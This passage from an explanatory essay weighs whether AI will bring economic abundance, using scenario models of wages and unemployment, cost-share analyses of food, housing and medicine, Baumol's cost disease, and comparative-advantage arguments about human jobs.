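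Each scenario sets how many tasks AI can do, how often firms use it for them, how much it saves, how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one, and how many new tasks appear. In the modest scenario, AI raises productivity by 35 percent on the tasks it touches and automates half of them. In the extreme scenario, it more than doubles productivity on those tasks, automates 90 percent of them, and creates no new ones. The changes in GDP and wages below are for 2030, relative to a path on which AI never spread.

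| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of workers' tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

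The extreme scenario shows how much the wage gain in the earlier example depended on the machines being free. By the simple formula, automating 30 percent of the work at no cost would double pay. In this scenario AI does the work at about 45 percent of the old cost, which reduces the gain to 30 percent even if investors will supply any amount of capital at the old return. Under the main assumption about capital, the gain is 9.7 percent. If capital responds only a third as strongly, the average wage is 9.2 percent lower than it would be without AI.

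The 9.7 percent rise in average pay overstates the gain to workers because it counts only people who have jobs. In the extreme scenario, overall unemployment is 11.9 percent and total pay is only 0.5 percent higher than without AI. The average rises because about the same amount of pay goes to fewer people. Income from capital is 81 percent higher.

Cognitive workers lose partly through lower pay and partly through lost jobs, and the balance depends on how quickly wages adjust. Korinek and colleagues assume that cognitive pay closes half the gap to its new level each year. If pay adjusted at once, it would end up 42 percent below the path without AI, but only 2.6 percent of cognitive workers would be unemployed. They calculate that, in the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 percent of GDP could make up cognitive workers' losses and still leave everyone else over 20 percent better off.

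Workers who leave cognitive jobs move toward mostly physical ones, such as wiring houses or driving trucks, whereas the abundance scenario predicts a move into strategy and care. Pay falls for the group that includes managers, counselors, teachers and nurses, and rises for the group that includes health aides and personal carers.

This is weak evidence against the abundance scenario, because the model assigns everyone in a group the same wage and so can't show whether a chief strategist would fare differently from a data-entry clerk. The gains for physical work also follow from an assumption, since the economists based the groups on how people use AI today, mainly Claude, and left out any rapid progress in robotics. That is largely why they stop at 2030. If robots could wire houses, displaced office workers would have fewer jobs to move into.

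The model also leaves out financial crises, shortfalls in consumer spending and most of the ways AI might speed up AI research. It doesn't follow individual workers, so someone who changes occupation immediately earns the full wage of the new one, which few people manage in practice. Anthropic's companion page, *What will our economic future look like?*, lists objections from outside reviewers. Some doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, and more than one thought the model might underestimate how much AI could accelerate technology.

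The public seems to expect something in the middle. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 US adults what AI would be able to do by 2030 and how widely people would use it. When they entered the answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher than it would be without AI, close to the substantial scenario. Opinions differed widely, and about 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it.

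### When a machine does only part of a task

Firms often automate only part of a task, although the simplest version of the task model assumes that either a person or a machine does all of it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest choice even in the long run. An AI system becomes more accurate with more data and computing, but each further improvement costs more than the last. A bakery might cheaply install a camera that spots most of the burnt loaves, but improving it to catch the last few could cost more than paying someone to look for them.

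The researchers tested this on 420 tasks that involve seeing, such as inspecting products. If each firm builds its own system, automation makes economic sense for only about 11 percent of the pay that goes to those tasks, and most of the saving comes from partial automation. When many firms share one system, they split the cost of developing it, so automation makes economic sense for many more tasks, and the systems typically do most of each task. Companies already sell chatbots and AI agents as shared systems, so partial automation may protect fewer office jobs than we would expect from the 11 percent figure.

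*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models the cost of handing work between people and AI, and finds that the gains from automation depend on how the tasks AI can do are arranged in the workflow, as well as on how many there are. Suppose AI can do the first and third steps of an insurance claim but a person has to do the second. The claim then changes hands twice, and explaining the case each time can use up the savings. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) shows that where large teams work more cheaply than small ones, teams of AI systems can also lower costs without any system getting better at any task.

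### Expert and inexpert tasks

Two jobs can lose the same amount of routine work and fare very differently. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over many tasks in both jobs. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept problem solving, while inventory clerks lost mostly skilled tasks, such as checking stock against price rules, and kept counting and shelving.

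| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39 percent after inflation, while almost a third of their jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13 percent after inflation, while their number nearly tripled.

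Autor and Thompson explain this by assuming that each worker must do all of a job's tasks that machines don't do. Experts can do the simple tasks, but beginners can't do the expert ones. If a machine takes over the expert tasks, more people qualify for the job, and competition among them lowers pay. If it takes over the simple tasks, fewer people qualify, and pay goes up.

To test this across 303 occupations, the economists compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. They scored a task as more expert if its description used rarer, more specialized words. Occupations that lost simple tasks tended to gain pay and lose jobs relative to the rest of the economy, while those that lost expert tasks tended to do the opposite. The economists acknowledge that an occupation could also shrink if its workers became more productive and customers didn't want much more of what they made.

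This is a problem for the abundance scenario. If AI takes over a manager's reports and scheduling and leaves only the hard strategic decisions, the theory predicts higher pay but fewer people who can do the job, while the scenario depends on large numbers of people moving into such work. If AI takes over a nurse's clinical judgment and leaves only reassurance, which many more people can offer, the theory predicts more jobs at lower pay. The second prediction holds only if comforting people well is not itself an expert skill.

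The evidence is weakest for work that relies on strategy or emotional reasoning. Executives' task descriptions are full of vague phrases such as "prepare plans", so the method gives executives low expertise scores, and among managers higher scores went with lower pay. The health service category contained only two occupations, dental assistants and health aides.

### Progress where AI is weak

Autor and Thompson look at which tasks a machine removes from a job. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) examine what happens when AI improves at things people still do better. Every problem in their model needs two kinds of knowledge, and AI is stronger than people in one and weaker in the other. For example, a system might be good at financial analysis but poor at judging whether two founders can work together.

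In one version of the model, AI systems work on problems and ask a person for help when they get stuck. Computing is plentiful and people's time is scarce, so a person's pay depends on how often their help solves the problem. If the AI gets stuck on 50 problems out of 100 and a person can help with 20 of those, help is useful 40 percent of the time.

If the AI improves at financial analysis, it might solve 10 of the 30 problems that the person couldn't help with. The person then gets 40 requests for help instead of 50 and still solves 20, so their success rate rises from 40% to 50%, and their pay rises too. In the model, AI progress in areas where it is already ahead never lowers labor income.

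Progress in the AI's weak area can raise or lower pay, depending on whether the person and the AI can combine partial answers. Suppose they can, and the AI does the financial analysis while the person judges the founders. As the AI gets better at judging people, the problems it becomes able to solve alone are ones the pair was already solving together. If there are 10 of these, the person now helps with 10 problems out of 40, so the person's usefulness drops to 25 percent and pay falls. In this case, if people are good enough at judging founders, labor income is highest when AI is excellent at analysis and useless at judging people.

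If the person and the AI can only exchange complete answers, the person cannot solve a problem whose financial half is too hard for them, so many of the problems that the AI now solves alone may be ones the person could not have solved. If the AI solves 20 more problems and the person could have helped with only 2 of them, help is useful in 18 cases out of 30, or 60 percent, and pay rises. This happens only if the AI is far ahead of people in its strong area.

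The two economists treat all people as identical, so their model leaves out inequality between workers. They also point out that studies in which people and AI together outperform either alone don't show which case applies, because pooling complete answers would produce the same result as combining partial ones. Strategy and care seem closer to the first case, since a manager can add knowledge of the staff to a machine's analysis. If so, AI's progress in reading people would reduce pay in the work that the abundance scenario reserves for humans.

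### Rising wages and a falling labor share

If the labor share drops from 60 to 45 percent, pay still goes up as long as output per hour grows by more than a third. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) prove that, in a competitive economy where doubling all inputs doubles output, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on the amount of capital per hour of work. They estimate that the labor share is above that level in all 12 rich countries they studied, so further automation should raise wages. They also estimate that the falling share produced 16 percent of US wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

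The estimates don't hold up, because they change with the unit in which the economists measure capital. For the United States they put the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at 0.92. If it were exactly 1, the percentage change in the wage for a 1 percent *rise* in the labor share would be

1 − λ × ln(k)

where λ (lambda) is the labor share, *k* is capital per hour of work and ln is the natural logarithm. Take a labor share of 0.62 and $180 of capital per hour, roughly the values that their published US result implies. A 1 percent *fall* in the labor share then raises wages by about 2.2 percent, close to the 2.4 percent they report. Now measure the same capital in cents, so that *k* is 18,000. The same fall raises wages by 5.1 percent. Measured in thousands of dollars, *k* is 0.18, and the fall *lowers* wages by 2.1 percent.

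The economy is the same in all three calculations. The formula compares dollars of capital with hours of work, but it leaves out how much of a task a dollar's worth of machinery can do compared with an hour of someone's time. Without that, it can't show whether automation helps workers. The 16 percent figure is unreliable too, because it depends on the same logarithm.

The theorem itself doesn't have this problem, but it doesn't show whether a given country's labor share is above or below the best level. Korinek and colleagues' model does compare the cost of machines with the cost of workers, and in it wages can rise or fall as the labor share falls. In the extreme scenario, if investors supply any amount of capital at the old return, the labor share falls to 49 percent and the average wage rises by 30 percent. If capital is slow to expand, the labor share falls to 41 percent and the average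 wage drops by 9 percent.

In such models, automating a task lowers labor's share of income because the pay for that task goes to the owners of capital. But when tasks are complements, spending also shifts toward the work that people still do, which raises labor's share. This second effect is related to Baumol's cost disease. In the model by Farboodi and colleagues, the first effect is larger, so capital's share keeps growing.

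Autor and Kausik also assume that firms compete. If the labor share falls because a few large firms use their market power to raise prices or hold down pay, Autor and Kausik would expect wages to fall too, with no gain in productivity to make up for it.

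## Food, housing and medicine

The value of a wage depends on what it can buy. Food, housing and health care made up more than half of the average American household's spending in 2023, and housing alone made up a third. Employers and governments also paid for much of the medical care, in addition to what households spent. Automation can make these goods cheap only if it can do the expensive parts of producing them.

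### The most that automation can save

Suppose flour makes up a fifth of the cost of a pizza, and the pizzeria needs the same flour, rent and staff for every pizza it makes. A pizza then costs a tenth less if flour halves in price, and a fifth less if flour becomes free. The percentage saving equals the input's share of the cost multiplied by the percentage fall in the input's cost, so it can never exceed that share.

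The rule assumes that inputs are used in fixed proportions, which is too strict in some cases. When the bakery in the earlier example automated a fifth of its work for free, it cut the labor in each loaf by 36 percent, because it used more of the automated tasks and less of the others. Similarly, a cheap drug can replace hospital care. But if sellers don't compete for buyers, the price may fall by less than the cost.

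### Food

The United States automated most of its farm work long ago. About 41 percent of American workers had farm jobs in 1900. The share fell to 16 percent by 1945 and 4 percent by 1970, and it has been below 2 percent since about 2000. Growing 100 bushels of corn took roughly 147 hours of labor in 1900 and about 3 in the early 1980s. Tractors replaced some 25 million horses and mules, which freed the land that had grown their feed, about a quarter of harvested cropland. Hybrid seed, fertilizer and pesticides raised the yield of each acre. Farm output nearly tripled between 1948 and 2021.

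Food became much cheaper. Americans spent 17 percent of their disposable income on it in 1960 and about 10 percent by the late 1990s, and the share has stayed near that level since.

Farmers kept little of the gain, because people eat only slightly more when food gets cheaper. If the price of wheat falls by 20 percent and people buy 4 percent more of it, farmers as a group take in 17 percent less money. Those who couldn't cover their costs sold their farms and looked for work in towns. The shift out of farming is the best historical precedent for the abundance scenario, since machines took over the work, a basic good became plentiful and people found other jobs. But the shift took two or three generations, and some people were forced out, including many Black sharecroppers in the cotton South who lost their work to mechanical pickers after the Second World War.

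Machines can't repeat that gain on American farms, because farms now receive so little of what Americans spend on food. According to the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service, farms received 11.8 cents of each dollar that Americans spent on domestically produced food in 2024. They got 18.5 cents of each grocery dollar and 7.1 cents of each restaurant dollar. Even if farms gave their produce away, a $100 grocery bill would fall by only $18.50 and a $50 restaurant meal by about $3.55.

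Even that overstates what farm robots could save, because farms spend much of their income on fertilizer, fuel, feed and other supplies. After paying other industries, farms kept 6.7 cents of the food dollar, which had to cover wages, rent, machinery and the farmer's own living. The 88.2 cents that never reached farms went to processing, transport, shops and kitchens. If machines cut those costs by a quarter, food would be 22 percent cheaper, nearly twice the saving from free crops and livestock. Driverless trucks and automated warehouses therefore matter more to the price of food than better tractors.

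Robots are still spreading on farms. Dairy farmers have used milking robots for decades. Deere, the American machinery maker, sells tractors that can till a field with nobody in the cab, and a sprayer that uses cameras to distinguish weeds from crops. Farmers used the sprayer on more than a million acres in 2024, and Deere put the average herbicide saving at 59 percent. The sprayer saves chemicals more than labor, and grain farms use little labor anyway.

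In the 2017 farm census, labor made up about 12 percent of costs on all American farms but about 39 percent on those growing fruit and nuts. Start-ups have built robots that pick strawberries, but people still do most of the picking because ripe berries bruise easily and are often hidden behind leaves. If a farm gets $1.60 of the $4 that a shop charges for a box of strawberries and spends 39 percent of that on labor, a robot that did all the work at half the cost would cut the price by 31 cents, or about 8 percent.

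None of this would end hunger, because a shortage of food is not its main cause. Farms already supply close to 3,000 calories per person per day, more than most people need. Yet the United Nations estimated that 673 million people were hungry in 2024 and about 2.6 billion could not afford a healthy diet. In the United States, about one household in seven had trouble affording enough food at some point that year.

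In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), the economist Amartya Sen explained that people can starve even when the harvest is normal, because they can't grow food, buy it or get it from someone else. He estimated that Bengal had only about 5 percent less food in 1943 than its average over the previous five years, and more than in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending pushed up the price of rice, farm laborers' wages lagged far behind, and about three million people died. Some historians think the harvest was worse than Sen believed. People are losing access to food in a similar way in Sudan, where war has destroyed their livelihoods and blocked food from reaching them. Cheaper tractors elsewhere wouldn't help them.

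### Housing

The price of a house covers land, materials, labor and the cost of getting permission to build. In *Cost of Constructing a Home-2024*, Eric Lynch (2025) reports on a survey that the National Association of Home Builders, a trade group, conducted of its members. No official statistics are as detailed. Chicago Agent Magazine's *How much did it cost to build a new home in 2024?* lists the dollar amounts.

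| Part of the price of a new house, 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Construction (labor and materials) | $428,215 | 64.4% |
| Land, ready to build on | $91,057 | 13.7% |
| Builder's profit | $72,971 | 11.0% |
| Overhead | $38,248 | 5.7% |
| Sales commissions | $18,995 | 2.9% |
| Financing | $10,220 | 1.5% |
| Marketing | $5,633 | 0.8% |

Construction makes up a much larger share of the price of a house than farming does of the price of food. If wages are 40 percent of construction costs, a common rule of thumb, they come to about $171,000, or 26 percent of the price of the house. Robots that did all of that work at half the cost would make the house 13 percent cheaper.

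Permission to build has no row in the table because its cost is spread across the other rows. Waiting for approval adds to financing and overhead, and a shortage of approved plots raises the price of land. In 2021 the same association estimated that regulation of all kinds accounted for nearly 24 percent of the price of a new house. The association lobbies for builders, so that figure is probably at the high end.

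#### Why building has not become more productive

In the United States, the number of homes built per construction worker hardly changed between 1900 and 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and fell steeply after 1970 (D'Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026, *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?*). The fall between 1970 and 2000 was 40 percent, according to a summary of their work by ITIF (2025), a technology think tank. Construction productivity is now close to its 1930s level, whereas the American car industry went from 4.8 cars per employee in 1939 to about 25 in 2020.

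Counting homes leaves out some improvement, since new houses have become larger and better equipped. But even if the typical house had grown by a third between 1970 and 2000, floor space per worker would have fallen by about a fifth.

D'Amico and colleagues blame local rules on land use, which became much stricter around 1970. Large projects let builders work like manufacturers. In the late 1940s, Levitt & Sons split house construction into about 26 steps and sent specialized crews from plot to plot. At its peak, it finished some 30 houses a day on Long Island. When a town allows only a handful of houses at a time, no firm can work that way. Firms stay small and have little reason to invest in new methods that they can use on only a few houses.

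Their evidence fits this account. Building firms are smaller and less productive where the rules are stricter. Patents per employee in construction and manufacturing moved together through the 1950s, but after 1970 they rose sharply in manufacturing and fell in construction. Manufacturers now spend at least ten times as large a share of revenue on research. The economists calculate that American home builders would be about 60 percent more productive if their firms were as large as those in manufacturing. That would take roughly $64,000, or nearly 10 percent, off the average house in the table.

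The 60 percent figure assumes that half of the observed link between size and productivity is causal. That share is a guess, because good builders may grow larger rather than large builders becoming good. Construction productivity has also been weak in other rich countries with different planning systems, so American land rules are unlikely to be the only cause. Sites also differ in soil, slope and weather. A dozen subcontractors may have to work in sequence, and a firm that buys expensive machines can go bankrupt when a housing slump leaves them idle.

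#### Factories and robots

Building houses, or large pieces of them, in a factory avoids the differences between sites. This has worked in Sweden, where most detached houses are made from factory-built parts. American manufactured homes, which leave the factory nearly complete, cost about half as much per square foot as houses built on site, not counting land, though they are simpler. Yet shipments of these homes fell from about 576,000 in 1972 to about 100,000 in 2024, partly because many towns restrict where people may put them.

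The start-up Katerra tried to do the same for apartment buildings. It raised about $2 billion, bought factories and design firms, and filed for bankruptcy in 2021. A housing factory has to pay for its building and staff every month, so it needs a steady stream of similar orders, which local rules and the housing cycle make hard to get. Finished rooms are also bulky, so they are expensive to move by truck.

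Robots on building sites so far do single jobs, such as laying bricks, marking floor plans on concrete or finishing drywall. The cost-share rule explains why this barely affects prices. Framing is the largest job that builders can easily move into a factory. In the builders' survey, it accounts for about a sixth of construction costs, and so for about 11 percent of the price of the house. A factory or robot that framed a house for free would save the buyer about 11 percent, and one that did it for a third less would save under 4 percent.

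A humanoid robot that could do any job on a building site would change that calculation. It would have to work on muddy ground and in half-finished rooms it had never seen, the kind of task Moravec's paradox describes.

#### Where the saving goes

Cheaper construction may not make homes cheaper. Suppose houses in a town sell for $600,000 each, made up of $400,000 for construction and $200,000 for the plot. The council allows 500 new houses a year. A new building method then cuts construction costs to $300,000 per house.

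Buyers will still pay $600,000, because the number of houses hasn't changed and the same people are bidding for them. A builder who can buy a plot for $200,000 would now make an extra $100,000, so rival builders bid the price of the plot up to $300,000. The house still sells for $600,000, and the landowner gets the whole saving.

If the council allowed as many houses as people wanted and the town had plenty of land, builders would put up more until competition drove the price down to $500,000. Most places are somewhere in between. Where a town lets building increase a little, prices fall a little and landowners keep the rest of the saving. In a city center, landowners would keep some of the saving even under permissive building rules, because only so many people can live near the center, though taller buildings make room for more.

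AI could save architects and officials time on housing approvals by drafting applications and checking plans against the building code. But this wouldn't change the number of houses a council is willing to allow, which depends on voters, many of whom own homes nearby and don't want their value to fall.

Even a big improvement in homebuilding would take decades to reach most people, because the United States adds new homes equal to only about 1 percent of its housing stock each year. Most people in 2036 will live in a home that already exists. Land for housing may also become scarcer if data centers and robot factories bid for the same sites. This possibility matters most for an economy in which machines can do all the work.

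### Medicine

The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, or 18 percent of its economy, according to the official accounts in CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*. Hospitals received 31 percent, doctors and clinics 21 percent and prescription drugs 9 percent, according to The Fiscal Times' *Healthcare Spending Jumped to $5.3 Trillion, or 18% of Economy, in 2024* (2026). The rest included nursing homes, dentists, home care and insurance administration. Free prescription drugs would lower the total by at most 9 percent, unless they also kept people out of hospital. AI has made the most progress in diagnosis and drug discovery, but most of the money is spent on care that people deliver in person.

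#### Diagnosis

The best evidence on AI in diagnosis comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other group, software rated each mammogram, sent it to one or two radiologists, and helped them find suspicious areas.

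Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, against 73.8 percent without it. Doctors correctly cleared 98.5 percent of healthy women in both groups, so the extra detections did not bring more false alarms. The trial's main measure was the number of cancers found in the two years after a clear result, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial met its aim of showing that AI was not much worse.

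Radiologists also did 44 percent less screen reading, according to an interim analysis. Two radiologists normally read each scan, so cutting the workload by more than half would mean letting software clear some women without a person looking at their scans.

The saving in money is smaller. If reading scans made up a quarter of the cost of a screening program, cutting it by 44 percent would make the program 11 percent cheaper. Women would still need an appointment, a machine and someone to position them in it. The senior researcher, Kristina Lång, said that cost-effectiveness still had to be studied. Jessie Gommers, the lead author, suggested that radiologists could use the time for other clinical tasks and so shorten waiting times. Patients would then get more care for the same money, which is also a kind of abundance.

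#### Designing drugs and testing them

AI has made finding promising drug molecules much faster. Insilico Medicine reports spending about 18 months and $2.6 million to go from choosing a target, the protein a drug acts on, to having a candidate ready for its first safety tests. Santoro (2026), who reviewed the industry for ProMarket, puts the traditional time at four to six years.

After a drug is discovered, testing it on people takes a median of 8.3 years, and only about 7.9 percent of the candidates that begin this testing are approved, according to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*. If discovery now takes one and a half years instead of five, the total time falls from about 13 years to 10.

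Drug trials have three phases. Phase 1 tests the drug's safety in a few dozen people. Phase 2 tests whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Santoro cites a Boston Consulting Group analysis in which 80 to 90 percent of drugs found with AI passed Phase 1, compared with about half of drugs in general. The AI-found drugs passed Phase 2 about 40 percent of the time, which is typical for all drugs.

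*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* attributes the split to what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI is good at designing molecules that the body tolerates. Phase 2 mostly tests the biology, such as whether blocking a certain protein will slow a disease. This is harder to predict because researchers only partly understand most diseases and have far less data to train a model on.

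Success in Phase 1 also saves less money than it seems to, because a drug that passes moves on to a more expensive trial, which it may fail. Santoro gives average costs of about $4 million for a Phase 1 trial, $13 million for Phase 2 and at least $20 million for Phase 3. The table uses those figures and assumes that half of the drugs that reach Phase 3 are approved.

| | Ordinary drugs | Better at Phase 1 | Better at Phase 2 |
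|---|---|---|---|
| Pass Phase 1 | 50% | 85% | 50% |
| Pass Phase 2 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Win approval, of all that start | 10% | 17% | 15% |
| Trial costs per approved drug | $145 million | $129 million | $110 million |

Raising the Phase 1 pass rate from 50 to 85 percent, about the improvement AI appears to have produced, would cut trial costs per approved drug by 11 percent. Raising the Phase 2 rate from 40 to 60 percent would cut them by 24 percent. The full cost of developing a drug is much higher than the trial costs, with estimates from $879 million to $2.6 billion per approved drug, because companies also pay for laboratory research and failed projects and wait years for a return.

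The pass rates come from small samples. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of 24 drugs passed Phase 1 and 4 of 10 passed Phase 2. With so few drugs, the true Phase 2 rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 percent, so AI could be raising it a great deal or lowering it. Newer data show a similar pattern. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that small companies using AI passed Phase 1 in 75 percent of cases over the latest three years and did about as well as their peers in Phase 2. Across the whole industry, success rates did not change and development took longer, partly because companies struggled to enroll patients.

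By October 2026 American regulators had not approved any drug discovered or designed by AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis. About 70 percent of patients who took it in Phase 3 trials had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, against 11 to 13 percent on a placebo. In a comparison with a rival pill, 35 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 14 percent on the rival. The Food and Drug Administration is due to decide on it in mid-March 2027. But Nimbus Therapeutics, which discovered the drug, used physics simulations alongside machine learning on a target that was already known. Nimbus's head of research has rejected the label "first AI-approved drug".

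Rentosertib, Insilico's drug for a disease that scars the lungs, is a better test because AI picked the target as well as the molecule. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 milliliters on a placebo. That is encouraging, but the trial lasted only 12 weeks. A Phase 3 trial of about 320 patients started in 2026, and its organizers expect the main results in October 2029. Each patient has to take the pills for a year, which more computing can't shorten.

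Other candidates have failed. Recursion dropped its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 after the early signs of benefit faded, and Verge Genomics's drug for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, did not get past an early trial. Investors still expect a lot from the field. Isomorphic Labs (2026), a drug company owned mainly by Google's parent, raised $5 billion in November 2026, before any of its own drugs had entered human trials.

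Regulators could ask for fewer or shorter trials, and some delay is avoidable. But six of the ten AI-discovered drugs that reached Phase 2 failed there, and without the trials, patients would be taking those drugs.

#### Care in person

Hospitals spend more than half of their money on staff, according to the American Hospital Association, so hospital pay is about 17 percent of all US health spending. If machines took over a fifth of hospital staff's work, mainly notes, scheduling and billing, at no cost, US health care would cost about 3.5 percent less. Chatbots can offer talking therapy, and researchers have tested some in trials, but they can't help a patient out of bed, change a dressing or put in a drip, and robots still do such manual work badly.

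Laws further limit the savings. California requires at least one nurse for every five patients on an ordinary hospital ward and one for every two in intensive care. If software halves the time a nurse spends on records, the hospital must still employ the same number of nurses, though each has more time for patients. Only licensed clinicians may prescribe most drugs. Since 1997, the US Congress has also capped the number of hospital training posts funded by Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, which limits the supply of new doctors no matter how fast AI can teach medical students.

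These rules can change. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system renew some prescriptions for chronic conditions. Licensing and staffing rules also protect patients, who can't easily tell a good clinician from a bad one, so loosening them carries a risk that building more houses doesn't.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economists William Baumol and William Bowen asked why orchestras and theaters were always short of money. Four people take about as long to play a string quartet today as in Beethoven's time, yet musicians' pay has risen with everyone else's. Services whose productivity grows slowly become more expensive relative to other things, an effect now known as Baumol's cost disease.

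In a hypothetical economy with two kinds of work, baking and caring for the sick, one hour of work produces either ten loaves or one hour of care. Everyone earns the same, because workers would otherwise leave the worse-paid job, so an hour of care costs as much as ten loaves. People want one hour of care for every ten loaves. Baking then becomes more productive, while an hour of care still takes an hour of work.

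| Loaves baked per hour | Price of an hour of care | Share of work spent on care | What a 40-hour week buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 loaves | 50% | 200 loaves and 20 hours of care |
| 20 | 20 loaves | 67% | 267 loaves and 27 hours of care |
| 100 | 100 loaves | 91% | 364 loaves and 36 hours of care |

Care becomes ten times as expensive compared with bread, but nobody is worse off. A week's pay buys more of both, because the hours saved in baking go into care. The "disease" is a side effect of getting richer, though it limits how much richer people get. Bakers become ten times as productive, but consumption rises by only 82 percent, and even free bread would at most double it.

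The cost disease affects some parts of food, housing and medicine more than others. In food, it raises the cost of cooking and serving more than that of crops, and restaurant meals are one reason farms get a shrinking share of food spending. In housing, it affects repairs and on-site work, where the problem is worse than in Baumol's own example because productivity has fallen. If pay doubles across the economy while each builder produces 40 percent less, the labor in a house costs 3.3 times as much. Land becomes more expensive for a different reason, because nobody can make more of it where people want to live. In medicine, the cost disease raises the price of nursing, surgery and home care, but not of reading scans or designing molecules.

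American prices fit this pattern over the long run. Since 2000 the price of hospital services has more than tripled, while the price of televisions has fallen by more than 90 percent. Hospital mergers and the way insurance hides prices from patients also explain part of the increase in hospital prices. The pattern is hard to see in a single year. In 2024 health care prices rose about 2.4 percent, roughly in line with prices in general, and accounted for only about a third of the growth in health spending. Greater use of care and more complex treatment accounted for half.

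Baumol's reasoning also assumes that pay rises together in every job, and AI may change that. In the extreme scenario by Korinek and colleagues, pay rises for health aides and falls for nurses. Home care would then become more expensive and nursing possibly cheaper. If many former office workers retrained as aides, home care would become cheaper too, because aides would earn less.

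## What comparative advantage guarantees and what it does not

The abundance scenario's third premise is that people keep a comparative advantage in strategy and emotional reasoning. People will almost certainly have a comparative advantage in something, even if machines are much better at everything, unless people and machines face exactly the same trade-offs. But that advantage may not be in strategy or emotional reasoning, and the work may not pay enough to live on.

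### Wine and cloth

A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less to make it than another producer would. The classic example comes from the economist David Ricardo's *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817). He supposed that Portugal could make both cloth and wine with less labor than England. A certain quantity of cloth took a year's work from 90 men in Portugal and 100 in England, and a certain quantity of wine took 80 men in Portugal and 120 in England.

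One lot of wine takes England as much work as 1.2 lots of cloth, but it takes Portugal only as much as 0.89 lots. So Portugal should make wine and England cloth. If they swap one lot for one lot, England gets its wine for the work of 100 men instead of 120, and Portugal gets its cloth for the work of 80 men instead of 90.

Both countries gain at any price between 0.89 and 1.2 lots of cloth for the wine. At 1.19, nearly all the gain goes to Portugal, and at 0.90 nearly all of it goes to England. The labor figures alone don't determine where in that range the price falls.

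### Why limited compute might protect jobs

The economics blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, applied Ricardo's reasoning to a future in which AI does every task better than people. He began with the textbook example of an investor who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals. The secretary has a job because the investor's time is limited. Smith argues that compute limits AI in the same way. However much compute companies build, the supply at any moment is finite, and human brains and muscles don't use any of it.

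Suppose an hour on a block of compute can produce a medical appointment worth $1,000 or electrical engineering worth $2,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. If the AI sees the patient, the compute produces $1,000. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees the patient, they produce $2,200 together. The doctor therefore keeps the appointment, even though the AI's would be worth five times as much. Smith also thinks such work could pay very well, because people in a society made rich by AI might readily spend $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

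When Smith republished *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026, he stressed that such jobs are a possibility that depends on limits that apply to AI but not to people, such as scarce chips or restrictions on data centers. Some readers had objected that compute would become extremely cheap. Smith answered that more AI makes society richer, which raises demand for AI's most valuable uses, so the opportunity cost of using it for anything else keeps rising.

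That answer requires valuable new uses to appear as fast as new compute does. Suppose there is so much compute that its best remaining use is worth only $100 an hour. Providing a $1,000 AI appointment then means giving up only $100 of other work, and the patient sees the AI instead of the human doctor. Whether this happens depends on how much more people want from AI as they get richer, which comparative advantage doesn't determine.

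The economist Josh Hendrickson (2026), in *Is AI Taking All the Jobs?*, puts the argument as a rule. People do task *j* whenever

w / L(j) < c / A(j)

Here *w* is the hourly wage, *L(j)* is how much of the task a worker does in an hour, *c* is the price of a unit of compute and *A(j)* is how much of the task AI does with that unit. Each side is the cost of doing one unit of the task.

If AI improves at everything, the right-hand side falls for every task. Firms then want more compute and less labor, so wages fall relative to the price of compute until people are cheaper at some tasks again. Running more AI agents doesn't avoid this, because each agent needs compute, which raises the price of compute. Hendrickson also expects a richer economy to divide work into finer tasks, and cheaper labor to encourage people to invent new labor-intensive tasks.

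In this account, people stay employed because their relative pay falls. Hendrickson admits that if wages fell to the bare minimum needed to survive, comparative advantage would be "hardly something to hang one's hat on". In his view, what matters then is whether firms earn more by automating work or by creating new work for people.

### Reports and visits

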